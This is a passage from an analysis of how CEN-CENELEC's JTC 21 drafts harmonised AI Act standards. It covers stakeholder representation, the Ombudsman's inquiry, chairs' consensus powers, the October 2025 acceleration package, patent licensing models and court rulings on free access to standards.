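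### Organisations that take part without a vote

EU law provides for European organisations that represent interests that companies may neglect, and four of them follow JTC 21's work. ANEC represents consumers, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) represents workers, the Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) represents environmental interests, and Small Business Standards (SBS) represents smaller companies. They can comment on drafts and send experts to meetings, but they do not vote on the standard.

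These organisations take an active part in the work, though to different degrees. SBS convenes Working Group 2, which drafts the standards on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in all the working groups. ETUC and SBS proposed a task group on inclusiveness, which ETUC leads and ANEC co-chairs. ECOS is less active and seems mainly to monitor the work. Other civil-society organisations, including the children's rights group 5Rights and the equality bodies' network Equinet, also send experts.

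The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000 in operating grants, and SBS has received €1.65 million in grants for specific activities, according to the European Commission. The grants are for all their standards work, of which AI is a small part. The Commission's evaluation of the standardisation law found that the money offsets most of their costs, but that long projects and a shortage of people with the right skills still limit what they can do.

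An expert from ANEC, a consumer organisation, can propose better wording for a draft, and the working group may accept it because it solves a problem. But ANEC has no vote, which matters when the working group refuses. Suppose ANEC wants the accuracy standard to require results for the group of job applicants that a system serves worse, and the working group allows an average across all applicants instead. A national body could threaten to vote no. ANEC would first have to persuade several national bodies to oppose the draft, in committees where consumer organisations may have no seat.

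The four organisations told the Commission's evaluators that the fragmented participation of their interests at national level harms their influence in Europe. EU law now rules out one remedy, giving ANEC a vote, for standards the Commission requests. Funding consumer experts in the national committees would fit the existing rules, and it would be best to start with a few large countries because their votes carry more weight.

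### Who sits on JTC 21

Estimates differ on how far companies dominate the committee. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, published a count of 143 JTC 21 members. Euronews (2025) reported that 54 of them represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 per cent. Civil society accounted for 9 per cent, or about 13 people. Microsoft and IBM had four members each, Google at least three and Amazon two.

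In March 2025, the task group on inclusiveness surveyed the experts in JTC 21's working groups about their nationality, gender and the interests they represent. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that the results showed civil-society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the experts. The Commission has no official statistics of its own.

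Both statements could be true, because they may cover different people and use different categories. The working groups have more than 1,000 experts, and Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members. A questionnaire's results also depend on who answers it, and civil-society experts may be more willing to answer questions about inclusiveness.

Consultants could account for much of the difference. Corporate Europe Observatory groups the 24 consultants with the companies. If they had described themselves as independent, only 38 per cent of the 143 people would have represented companies. A consultant may be independent or may work for a company that stands to gain from the standard, so nobody can say which classification is right without knowing the consultants' clients.

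Head counts are also a rough measure of influence. Committee members do not all attend the same meetings or write the same amount of text, and none votes as an individual. A better measure would record the affiliations of the people who proposed or opposed each change and of those who formed each country's position. The 55 per cent figure shows that commercial interests have a large presence, but not that they decided the content of any standard.

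The Commission argues that industry's presence is reasonable because turning legal duties into technical specifications takes specialised knowledge, and companies are the main users of the result. These reasons justify having many industry experts, but they do not show how many experts should represent the people affected. For example, the engineers who build a hiring program know how to measure its errors, but this gives them no special authority to decide how many wrongly rejected applicants are acceptable.

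### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory raised its concerns with the European Commission in December 2024. The European Commission (2025) replied in January that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or for how the standards bodies produced them, and that it could only review the finished texts and decide whether to endorse them. In May, Corporate Europe Observatory requested the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. The Commission's digital department replied in August that it held no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly.

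By then the group had complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, on 16 July 2025. It made four requests:

- The Commission should publish the affiliations of the experts who develop harmonised standards.
- Consultants should declare their interests and name the clients they represent.
- The public should have access to the minutes and working documents of the committee and its working groups.
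- The Commission should make the representation of interests more balanced.

European Ombudsman Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that put 13 questions to the Commission. Anjinho also questioned the Commission's denial of responsibility, because the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2016 that the Commission must monitor the standards bodies' work in detail.

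The Commission had changed its position by the time it replied on 12 February 2026, and accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office's unit for regulation and compliance. But it maintained that the technical content was a matter for CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations with their own rules.

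The Commission argued that a draft has no legal effect before citation, so the court rulings on public access to EU law did not extend to drafts, minutes or agendas. It also argued that publishing these would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The legal distinction is clear, but by the time a standard is cited, the committee has already decided which tests to include. A reader of the finished standard cannot see which ones it rejected or why.

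The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because this would exclude companies that sell AI systems and deprive the committee of their expertise. That is a good argument against excluding people with a conflict, but a weaker one against making them disclose it, since JTC 21 could keep its industry experts and still publish who employs them. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

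CEN and CENELEC replied that they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards. They pointed to a website, a LinkedIn group and the inclusiveness newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. These channels help people follow the projects and find out when they can comment, but they don't show which interests supported or opposed a particular clause.

In a letter of 30 April 2026, published with the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified in its reply how it monitors the work and tries to include more groups. Anjinho asked for a meeting about the remaining issue, whether the Commission has legal means to make the standards bodies more open. Anjinho also noted that the Court of Justice had not decided whether the public interest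 could also require access to minutes and lists of participants.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, and the European Ombudsman announced the outcome two days later. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to involve civil society. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

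The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to follow these suggestions, and the suggestions would not change who votes. The Commission's current request already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have involved smaller companies and civil society. The July 2026 amendment requires a further request, in which the Commission could ask for a breakdown of experts by employer and type of interest. CEN and CENELEC may refuse a request, so the Commission would probably have to negotiate the terms with them first.

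## What a neutral chair can do to end a deadlock

National votes can settle a dispute only once a draft reaches a ballot, and the committee's chair must first judge whether the members agree well enough to hold one. The chairs of SC 42 and JTC 21 cannot vote, but they decide how much weight an objection carries, and so whether a determined minority can keep a draft in committee. In October 2025 the boards that supervise JTC 21 went further by changing how the most delayed drafts would be finished, and several of the people leading the work objected.

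### The people who run the committees

The chair leads a committee's meetings, the secretary organises its documents and timetable, and a convenor leads each working group that drafts a text. CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) sets out the European rules for these posts. SC 42 follows the common ISO/IEC rules.

| Post | JTC 21 | SC 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | The secretariat nominates and the Technical Boards appoint, for up to six years, with extensions of up to three | The secretariat nominates and JTC 1 approves by a two-thirds vote, for up to six years, or nine with extensions |
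| Secretary | The national body that holds the secretariat appoints | The same |
| Convenor | JTC 21 appoints, for up to six years, with extensions of three | SC 42 appoints, for terms of up to three years, without limit |

Danish Standards held JTC 21's secretariat when the committee wrote its *Business Plan for JTC 21* (CEN-CENELEC, 2022), and Kim Skov Hilding of Danish Standards was the committee's secretary in September 2025. Sebastian Hallensleben chairs the committee and represented it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). The OECD's profile, *Sebastian Hallensleben*, lists his employer as Resaro, an AI testing company, and mentions earlier work for VDE, a German engineering association.

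Wael William Diab was SC 42's first chair, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs the committee's secretariat. ANSI also nominated Laura Lindsay, who will chair the parent committee, JTC 1, from 2027 to 2029, according to JSA's *Resolutions adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2026* (2026).

The national body that holds an ISO or IEC secretariat must provide the resources for it. The clauses on chairs and convenors don't provide for paying them, so their employers probably pay for most of their time.

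The chairs of JTC 21 and SC 42 must set aside their own countries' positions. JTC 21's chair and secretary must also "maintain strict impartiality", and SC 42's chair may not serve as a national delegate on the same committee. A general duty of impartiality also covers loyalty to an employer, but the specific rules deal only with loyalty to a country. A chair's employer may gain from stricter tests if it sells testing, or from looser tests if it sells AI systems. No published evidence shows that either committee's chair has favoured an employer.

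Convenors in SC 42 must also act without national allegiance. In Europe, the corresponding clause makes a convenor responsible only for the proper conduct of the work, although CEN-CENELEC's *Welcome to the world of European Standardization* (2026) includes impartiality among the general principles it presents to new committee officers. Organisations that represent one interest can hold the post. Small Business Standards, for example, convenes the JTC 21 group that wrote the quality management standard.

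Chairs, convenors and secretariats have considerable influence over procedure. A secretariat in ISO or IEC prepares the drafts, arranges how the committee deals with comments, and can propose cancelling a project that is far behind schedule or lacks support. A convenor can invite an outside expert to two meetings and report experts who have stopped contributing, who may then lose their place for a year. The chair sums up the discussion and makes sure the members confirm each decision in writing. If a committee argues for a day about an accuracy test, the chair's summary may determine which disagreements the members take up next.

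### When opposition counts as sustained

JTC 21's chair must first try to get every member to agree and, if that fails, must seek consensus. The chair then judges whether the committee has reached consensus or some members sustain their opposition. The chair also decides, in consultation with the secretary, when to submit a draft to a vote. If consensus is impossible "despite all efforts" and doubt remains, the national members can decide by majority, but the committee must record any sustained opposition.

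ITS Standards' *How we work*, from a CEN committee on transport technology, describes the convenor making a similar judgement earlier, by assessing agreement in the working group before the draft goes to the chair and secretary. CEN later measures consensus among its national members by counting the votes in the final ballot, according to its *Enquiry/Formal Vote*. A chair who misjudges support may therefore send forward a draft that the members reject.

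The European drafting rules do not set a number of meetings or months after which opposition counts as sustained. Suppose three countries insist for a year that the test for hiring programs must report the result for the worse-served group of applicants, while the rest prefer an average. The chair has several options:

- The chair can treat the objection as substantial and keep the draft in committee.
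- The chair can ask the members to decide by majority and record the three countries' opposition.
- The chair can suggest a compromise, such as reporting both results without a pass mark for either.

A chair could defend any of these decisions as an honest reading of the rules, but they lead to different tests.

The European rules also require the committee to record sustained opposition from participating partner organisations, which can include consumer, social and environmental groups. A group with no vote can therefore have its objection formally recorded, which may help it persuade national bodies before the ballot. In SC 42, by contrast, the committee should not assume that an outside organisation's refusal to support a document is sustained opposition.

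If doubts about consensus persist, JTC 21 can publish the text as a technical specification instead of a European standard. That ends the deadlock, but a technical specification is not a harmonised standard, so companies that follow it gain no presumption of conformity.

A member can appeal if it believes a committee has mishandled its objection. ISO and IEC have separate appeal procedures for decisions by a subcommittee, a technical committee and the technical management board. A national body can also complain that a secretariat persistently fails in its duties. For SC 42, JTC 1 can move the secretariat to another country by majority vote.

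In Europe, the Technical Boards rule on appeals, and an appeal can delay the final step even after the members have approved a standard. A chair who overrides a determined opponent may therefore only move the delay to a later stage, so the chair has a practical reason to keep negotiating even when a majority is ready to proceed.

### How a chair differs from a coin toss

In Farrell and Simcoe's war-of-attrition model, a neutral party can end the contest by choosing one of the proposals at random. A committee chair cannot openly do this, because consensus involves reconciling opposing arguments, which a coin toss does not do. The chair cannot cast a deciding vote either. Under SC 42's rules, if members split equally, the question goes back for further discussion.

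A chair may, however, know something about which proposal is better. In the earlier worked example, where the winner gets twice as much as the loser, the better of two tests has an average quality of 2/3 and the worse one 1/3. If a chair could steer the committee to the better test at the start with probability p, the expected quality would be

p × 2/3 + (1 − p) × 1/3 = (1 + p)/3

An immediate coin toss is right half the time (p = 0.5) and gives 0.50. Letting the companies hold out gives 0.53 after discounting for the delay, so the chair does better than that if p is above 60 per cent. A coin toss at the best possible moment gives 0.57, and the chair would have to be right about 72 per cent of the time to beat it.

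An experienced chair might manage that when the question is which of two tests gives the same result in different laboratories. It would be harder when each company has private evidence about its own test. The calculation also assumes that members immediately accept the chair's view, which a chair without a vote cannot guarantee.

A chair who always favours the same company would do no better than a coin toss, because that company has the better test only half the time. Both companies would also know the result in advance, so the favourite would have no reason to concede and its rival would have no reason to wait or to improve its test. Nobody would learn anything from the contest about the quality of the tests.

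The chair can also suggest compromise wording, which the model does not allow. If one side wants a maximum error rate of 4 per cent and the other wants 8, the chair can suggest 6. But if both sides expect the chair to split the difference, they may open with 2 and 12 instead. Bonatti and Rantakari found a similar problem with impartial decision-makers.

A chair under pressure to deliver may also accept wording that requires only an "appropriate" error rate, which lets the provider choose the number. The neutral party in the model cannot make this mistake because it must adopt one of the two complete proposals.

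### The acceleration package of October 2025

By September 2025, the slides that JTC 21's secretariat prepared for the Council of the European Union listed some mild remedies, which saved effort without changing who had to agree. CEN, CENELEC and the secretariat had shortened administrative processing and allocated more resources. They had also asked national bodies to support new experts and to submit high-quality comments that reflected a national consensus.

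The Technical Boards paused new projects unrelated to the Commission's AI request. Two weeks later, they held a joint meeting from 14 to 16 October and adopted the package of exceptional measures to deliver the key standards by the fourth quarter of 2026.

The package changed the start and the end of the process. The boards asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts "for information and final comments" before public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC announced a single drafting group, but ETUC reported several. Neither named the six drafts. CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) identified their subjects as trustworthiness, datasets and bias.

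At the end of the process, the boards allowed JTC 21 to publish a draft without a formal vote if the public enquiry ballot was positive. This option probably already existed. The European rules let a committee skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry if it has accepted no technical changes, and the January 2026 edition does not list that clause among its revisions. CMS also noted that CEN and CENELEC were relying on existing rules to shorten the procedure.

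Skipping the formal vote saves its eight-week voting period and the time needed to prepare a final text, but the vote can be skipped only if the draft gets no technical corrections. Suppose a country finds during the enquiry that an accuracy test can hide a high error rate for older applicants. JTC 21 can correct the test and hold the formal vote, or publish the faulty version sooner and correct it in the next edition. A country that wants the correction immediately has more reason to vote against the draft, since a yes vote with comments may not change the test until the next edition.

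The leaders of several of the AI standards projects asked CEN and CENELEC in a letter to restore the consensus process, as MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported on 23 October. They argued that giving the drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' own rules and the core principles of standardisation. According to CMS, drafters also warned that the streamlined process was likely to seriously harm standardisation.

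CEN and CENELEC defended the decision the same day. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that they called it exceptional and said its purpose was timely delivery. In their published statement, they added that it was temporary and that they had consulted institutional partners and the European organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment. The working groups would still see each draft, and anyone could comment during the enquiry.

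The rules only partly support the project leaders. They authorise the Technical Boards to decide on working procedures, but require consensus in the committee before a draft goes to enquiry. A small group could therefore write the text without breaking that requirement, provided JTC 21 as a whole still reached consensus on it.

The objection in principle is stronger. Experts who help write a draft can insist on a test before the wording settles, while those who see it only for final comments have less time and must persuade others to reopen it. The enquiry does not fully make up for this, because most readers will not know which tests the small group rejected.

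The project leaders were also challenging the boards that normally hear appeals. The published accounts mention their letter but no formal appeal. According to ETUC, the dispute instead went to JTC 21's chair, who worked with the convenors and project leaders on a plan to carry out the measures while taking the experts' concerns into account. The chair could not overturn the boards' decision but could influence how the committee applied it.

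### For and against finishing drafts in a small group

A small group can compare alternatives line by line, which is difficult in a meeting of dozens of people. It can also take leverage away from an expert who has blocked a clause for a year in the hope that the other side will tire, because the group can write the text without waiting for an agreement.

ETUC reported that JTC 21 also received a new calendar at the Copenhagen plenary in November 2025, with strict limits on the time for resolving comments. Such limits can work because two sides that are merely stalling tend to settle just before a deadline, as Damiano and colleagues' model shows.

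A time limit can favour stricter or looser tests, depending on what happens to a disputed clause when time runs out. Suppose the draft requires a separate result for each group of applicants. Opponents of the clause have a reason to bargain if it stays unless the committee agrees to delete it, but they can wait for the deadline if it needs agreement to stay. A small group under pressure to finish may well leave such clauses out, because a missing test causes less immediate conflict than a disputed one.

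According to ETUC's account of the risk management standard, the working group set aside earlier contributions on a catalogue of risks to finish the standard sooner, and planned a separate project on them for 2026. This one example shows that a faster schedule can narrow a standard's content. It does not show that small drafting groups remove more material, because the working group made the choice itself.

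A small group could also leave out civil society. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 JTC 21 members, about 13 of them from civil society. A group of eight drawn at random from the 143 would have a 46 per cent chance of including none of the 13. Choosing only active experts could raise or lower that chance, depending on who has had the time and money to attend. JTC 21 could reduce the risk by reserving places for consumer and worker representatives and by publishing a list of the tests the group removed, with its reasons.

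### What happened to the delayed drafts

The drafts CMS identified missed the schedule JTC 21 set soon after the package. The table compares the plans ETUC reported with the latest recorded stages. The stages for datasets and bias come from Portail Qualité.

| Subject | Plan in late 2025 | Latest stage on record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Public enquiry from 23 January 2026 | Logging entered enquiry on 28 May; the other two became separate drafts |
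| Accuracy and robustness | Public enquiry from 11 February 2026 | Two separate projects since August; no enquiry recorded |
| Datasets | Working draft by early 2026 | In drafting in July |
| Bias | Working draft by early 2026 | In drafting in July |

The logging draft entered enquiry four months late, and work on accuracy and robustness was almost ten months behind by early December. The package therefore missed its own target for the drafts that most needed help, though they might have been even later without it.

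The shorter route to publication has not visibly succeeded yet either. EN 18286 went through the formal vote. The enquiries on risk management, logging and cybersecurity should have ended by late August, but by early December none of the three drafts was recorded as published. JTC 21 may have accepted technical changes, which would rule out the shorter route, or may still have been working through the comments.

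Part of the explanation may be that the package addressed the wrong problem. At the Copenhagen plenary, Commission officials supported the boards' measures but attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. A group of already active experts doesn't relieve that shortage, because it only moves them from one draft to another. ETUC noted that the datasets project still needed more contributions.

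Some of the delay also came from outside the committee. The Commission reviewed the cybersecurity draft in late 2025 and asked for improvements, and the drafters had to rewrite much of it. The Commission said it would assess every requested standard before the public enquiry. A chair cannot end that kind of delay by ruling that the members agree, because the objection comes from the institution that will decide whether to cite the standard.

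Critics mainly fear that a small group will remove a contested test that the full working groups would have kept. Outsiders cannot tell whether this has happened without access to the working drafts. The record so far gives little support for using small groups to meet deadlines. It gives more support for separating agreed subjects from disputed ones, as JTC 21 did with logging, although that postpones the disputes over accuracy and robustness.

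## Patent licensing, copyright and paid access to standards

A chair or a deadline can cut a dispute short, but neither changes why participants want their own proposals adopted. Patent licensing rules can, because they affect how much a company gains when a standard requires its technology. Copyright rules affect who can read and copy the standard, which matters to anyone who wants to criticise a test or repeat it.

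### Patents that a standard requires

A patent is essential to a standard if nobody can follow the standard without using the patented invention. Its owner could keep quiet about it until other companies have built products around the standard, and then charge them a high fee. Economists call this hold-up. Farrell and Simcoe mention the computer maker Dell, which agreed to grant free licences after the US Federal Trade Commission took action against it.

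ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union share a patent policy to prevent hold-up. Participants should report any patent they know of, their own or someone else's, that a draft might require. The owner then has three options:

- It can offer a free licence to everyone.
- It can offer to negotiate licences with everyone on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.
- It can refuse both, in which case the standard must not contain anything that depends on the patent.

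The three organisations do not judge whether a patent is valid, whether the standard requires it or what fee would be reasonable. Owners and users settle those questions between themselves or in court. CEN and CENELEC have a similar policy and add the word "fair", which gives the usual abbreviation FRAND. The cover of the EN 18286 draft, which iTeh Standards reproduces, carries a request for readers to report any relevant patents along with their comments.

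Non-discriminatory terms stop an owner from licensing a patent to its partners while refusing its competitors. The requirement that terms be "reasonable" is vaguer. Some bodies ask for more than reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The World Wide Web Consortium requires free licences. VITA, a trade association for computer hardware, and the engineering association IEEE have encouraged owners to announce their highest royalty before the committee chooses. Farrell and Simcoe compare such promises to payments between companies, because they give an owner something to offer in return for support.

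### What royalty limits do to delay and quality

In the war-of-attrition model, delay is proportional to v, the winner's advantage over the loser. A limit on royalties reduces v because it lowers the winner's payoff W and probably raises the loser's payoff L, since the loser pays less to use the standard. Patent disclosure can also reduce v if companies would otherwise suspect their rivals of holding patents on what those rivals propose.

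Farrell and Simcoe find that reducing the payoff from winning can lead companies to put either more or less work into their proposals. A larger payoff gives them a direct reason to improve their proposals, but it also makes both sides hold out longer, so the payoff comes later and is worth less.

They work out the balance for the Pareto distribution, in which a few proposals are exceptionally good. Suppose stronger patent rights raise the winner's payoff by one euro and reduce the loser's by k euros. If consumers pay the whole euro, k is 0, and if the loser pays it, k is 1. It can exceed 1 when overlapping patents reduce the industry's total profit. Stronger rights then increase the incentive to improve proposals only if

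k < (a + 2) / (a × (1 + v)²)

where a smaller a means that exceptional proposals are more common. In words, a bigger prize encourages better proposals as long as the loser bears little of its cost. The more the winner already gets compared with the loser, the less the loser can bear before the added delay outweighs the bigger prize.

The table applies their formula with a = 1. The incentive, which is a company's expected gain from raising the quality of its proposal by one unit, is then 2WL/(W + 3L). The payoffs are illustrative.

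| Royalty rule | W | L | v | Delay, compared with no limit | Incentive to improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 200 | 100 | 1 | 100% | 80 |
| Winner gives up 10 to the loser | 190 | 110 | 0.73 | 73% | 80.4 |
| Winner gives up 20 to the loser | 180 | 120 | 0.5 | 50% | 80 |
| Winner gives up 50 to the loser | 150 | 150 | 0 | None | 75 |
| Winner gives up 50 to consumers | 150 | 100 | 0.5 | 50% | 66.7 |

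Moving 20 from the winner to the loser halves the delay and leaves the incentive unchanged. If consumers get the benefit instead, the winner has to give up 50 for the same reduction in delay, and the incentive falls by a sixth. A royalty cap therefore reduces effort less when the savings go to the companies that argued for the other proposal.

A weaker incentive may even be an improvement. When a company improves a proposal that goes on to lose, it delays its rivals, and companies ignore that harm. In the Pareto example with a = 1, companies put more effort into their proposals than is best for their joint payoff whenever v is above about 0.22, which is the case in every row of the table except the equal split. Farrell and Simcoe conclude that standards bodies should set v lower than they would if delay did no harm.

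### Whether patents matter for AI tests

These results probably matter less for AI evaluations than for modems. Two modems can exchange data only if they use the same protocol, so a patent on the protocol affects every manufacturer. But a standard that requires the provider of a hiring program to choose and document a suitable metric seldom makes any patent essential, because the provider can choose another metric. European patent law also excludes mathematical methods as such, so nobody can patent an error rate, although a technical process that uses one may be patentable.

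A patent could become essential if a standard prescribed a particular technique, such as a way of generating adversarial examples for a security test. Judging by the subjects of the drafts, the cybersecurity and robustness standards are more likely to do this than the quality management standard. Committees might therefore have another reason to prefer a process requirement, because leaving the method open avoids disputes over patents as well as over which method is best.

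ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC publish the patent declarations they receive, so anyone can look up the declarations for a particular AI standard. The lists are weak evidence of which patents a standard requires. An owner may declare a patent that turns out not to be essential, and a list may omit a patent that nobody involved knew about. Simcoe found no clear link between patents and delay in internet standards, so better patent rules alone would probably not have made JTC 21 much faster.

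### Stakes that patent rules do not cover

A company can have a strong interest in a particular test without owning a patent on it. Farrell and Simcoe list a lead in product development and an existing customer base among the sources of vested interest. They quote a participant who described competitors refusing to endorse a technology that one company was ready to ship.

Several things could play the same role in AI standards, such as a company's existing compliance system built around ISO/IEC 42001, its software for one kind of bias test, or its private data on which its own product does well. Suppose that a standard for testing hiring programs is worth €10 million to each of two companies, but the loser has to spend €4 million on new tools and data. The loser then gets €6 million, and v is 0.67. If the winner published its tools and data, and this cut the loser's costs to €2 million, v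 would fall to 0.25 and the delay would fall by more than 60 per cent.

The common patent policy does not oblige the sponsor of an adopted test to share its reference data. The policy covers patents and similar rights in inventions, but not software copyright, trade secrets or test data. A committee that wanted the data shared would have to negotiate for it, perhaps by agreeing to adopt a test only if its sponsor makes the reference data available to everyone. This commitment would resemble a FRAND promise to license patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and it could matter more for AI evaluations than the patent promise does.

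Certification companies earn money when a standard gives auditors something to check, and a documented procedure serves that purpose as well as a difficult test does. Three of these companies, BSI, Bureau Veritas and DNV, have sponsored listings on the page where iTeh Standards sells EN 18286. BSI is also the United Kingdom's national standards body, so it votes on European drafts and sells the finished standards as well as certifying companies. This does not show that its certification business influenced its vote.

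Standards bodies can avoid such stakes by writing the standard before anyone has built a business on a particular method. Farrell and Simcoe call this anticipatory standardisation and point out that the committee then knows less about what will work. The designers of the internet's older address system, for example, did not foresee how many addresses the world would need.

Starting early with several rival standards can also backfire. An IEEE committee on ultra-wideband, a short-range wireless technology, gave up after three years because two factions, each with its own consortium, could not agree on a protocol.

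JTC 21 has little room to work this way. The Commission's request requires standards to reflect accepted good practice, and by the time a test is accepted practice, some companies have probably invested in it.

### Who pays for standards, and who owns the text

Standards bodies hold copyright in their documents and sell them. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues write in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) that the bodies depend on this income to organise meetings and check the quality of the texts, and that harmonised standards are among the documents in highest demand.

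National standards bodies set their own prices for European standards, and these can differ widely between countries, so the cost of EN 18286 depends on where a company buys it. The enquiry draft is about 55 pages long, and the cover of its Slovenian edition forbids copying any part of it.

The price of a single standard hardly matters to a company that sells high-risk AI systems, but a charity that wants to follow the whole subject would need the full set. Assuming a price of €150 each, the standards from the 14 main projects that serve the Commission's request would cost €2,100, and the charity would have to pay again for new editions.

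Income from sales also gives standards bodies a reason to finish a standard, but not to make it strict, because a text that lets the provider choose the metric can sell as well as one that prescribes it. This too is an inference, and no published evidence shows that sales have affected the content of an AI standard.

ISO and IEC claim copyright in their texts even when European standards reproduce them. If CEN adopts an ISO standard and the European version is free to read, so is the ISO text it contains. This gives ISO and IEC a reason to restrict what JTC 21 may reuse.

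EN 18286 largely avoids this problem because JTC 21 wrote it from scratch. The draft has no normative references, so a company can apply it without buying another standard. The draft borrows many definitions from the ISO/IEC rules, but a company needs to buy ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001 only to compare them with the European text.

The logging draft relies on ISO/IEC 24970 for some of its requirements, so a reader needs both documents to know what a provider must record.

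### The right to read a harmonised standard

In 2018 two non-governmental organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards on toys and chemicals. *Is It Really All About the Money*, a commentary on the case, explains that the Commission refused on the grounds that disclosure would harm CEN's commercial interests, and that the organisations relied on *James Elliott* in their reply. In that earlier judgment, the EU's Court of Justice had held that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

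The organisations lost in the EU's General Court in 2021 and appealed. On 5 March 2024, the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal (case C-588/21 P). It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people may need to read a harmonised standard to check whether a product complies with the law.

The Court did not decide whether harmonised standards can be protected by copyright. Its Advocate General, who gives the judges an independent opinion, had proposed that they should not be, according to CEN and CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024). CEN and CENELEC welcomed the Court's decision not to follow that argument. Euronews reported that they still believed their rights could limit what people do with a released text. The applicants' lawyers said the judgment would require "a full reset" of the European system.

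The judgment was narrower than the lawyers described. It concerned requests to the Commission for documents and did not order anyone to publish every harmonised standard. National standards bodies have since set up platforms that give access to these standards, according to IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of ‘Free access to harmonised standards’*.

A second judgment, in case C-155/24 on 21 April 2026, extended the principle to international standards that EU law makes binding. A Dutch foundation against youth smoking had asked the authorities to enforce the EU's limits on cigarette emissions. EU law requires laboratories to measure these emissions by ISO methods. The foundation objected that the methods leave open tiny holes in the filter, which smokers partly cover with their fingers and lips, so the measured emissions are too low.

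The Court held that people must have free and effective access to such standards so that they can check compliance. IBF Solutions adds that the EU must bear the cost, especially where copyright protects the standards. CEN and CENELEC (2026) again welcomed the ruling and stressed that the Court had left copyright untouched.

ISO and IEC have resisted wider access to their standards. On 27 September 2024 the Commission decided to grant requests for access to some international standards, and ISO and IEC asked the General Court to annul that decision. Their case, T-631/24, still appears to be pending. It challenges only the Commission's decision, although Lewis and colleagues describe it as an attempt to annul the judgment of March 2024.

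The Official Journal's notice, *Action brought on 6 December 2024* (2025), summarises ISO and IEC's arguments. They say that the judgment covered only harmonised standards, and that the Commission never assessed whether the public interest justified releasing international ones. They also say that the Commission failed to consult them, offered no fair compensation and agreed to give the texts to anyone in the world, including people not subject to EU law.

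The tobacco ruling weakens the claim that no public interest can justify disclosing an ISO standard, but it may support the claim for compensation, since the Court said the EU has to pay for access.

The 2024 reasoning should apply to EN 18286, which has been a cited standard since October 2026. It probably does not apply to ISO/IEC 42001, which the AI Act does not make binding. ISO/IEC 24970, the logging standard, is an intermediate case. If the Commission cites it, the international text will contain some of the requirements a provider meets to gain the presumption of conformity, which is a strong argument for letting people read it.

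### What free access would do to funding

Standards bodies mainly object that free access would take away the money that pays for standards. IBF Solutions, which sells product-safety software, also warns that national bodies would lose income and that this would probably affect the technical committees. It expects European and international standards to diverge, because CEN and CENELEC could no longer easily adopt ISO and IEC texts that remain on sale.

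The argument is plausible, but how strong it is depends on how people get access. A company that works with a standard every day may still pay for a copy it can search, annotate and share with its staff, even if anyone can read the text on a platform. The bodies would then lose sales mainly among occasional readers, many of whom would never have bought the standard. They would lose much more if anyone could download the standard for free and had the right to copy it.

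If sales did fall, the source of the replacement money would affect who has influence. Suppose a national AI committee had to raise €20,000 a year by charging each of its ten members €2,000. A large developer could easily pay this, but a consumer group might leave and lose its say in drafting standards that outsiders could now read for free. Public funding would avoid this problem but make the standards bodies more dependent on the Commission, which already decides which standards to request and which to cite.

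On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the EU's current law on standardisation. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists access to harmonised standards among the problems that led to the revision. According to *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026), the proposal would let other standards organisations contribute. Some of these, including the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium, already publish their standards free of charge and so do not depend on selling them. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text.

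### Who can check a test

The right to read a standard comes late for anyone who wants to change it. EN 18286 gained legal effect almost nine months after its public enquiry closed, and the Commission holds that the court rulings on access do not cover drafts. Critics therefore depend on national standards bodies for access during the enquiry. A researcher who first reads the standard after its citation and finds a weak test has to wait for a revision.

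Access is more useful for checking a provider's claims. Suppose the provider of the hiring program declares it 90 per cent accurate under a cited standard. A rejected applicant, or a trade union acting for several, needs the standard to find out whether that figure is an average that conceals the 74 per cent result for one group. If so, they have grounds to complain to an authority if the standard requires separate results, and have found a weakness in the standard if it permits the average.

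Besides the text of the standard, a laboratory would need the test data and access to the program to repeat the test, and neither court ruling provides these. If the standard lets the provider choose its own data, two laboratories can follow the same clauses and get different results, so even free access to the text would not let an outsider reproduce the declared figure.

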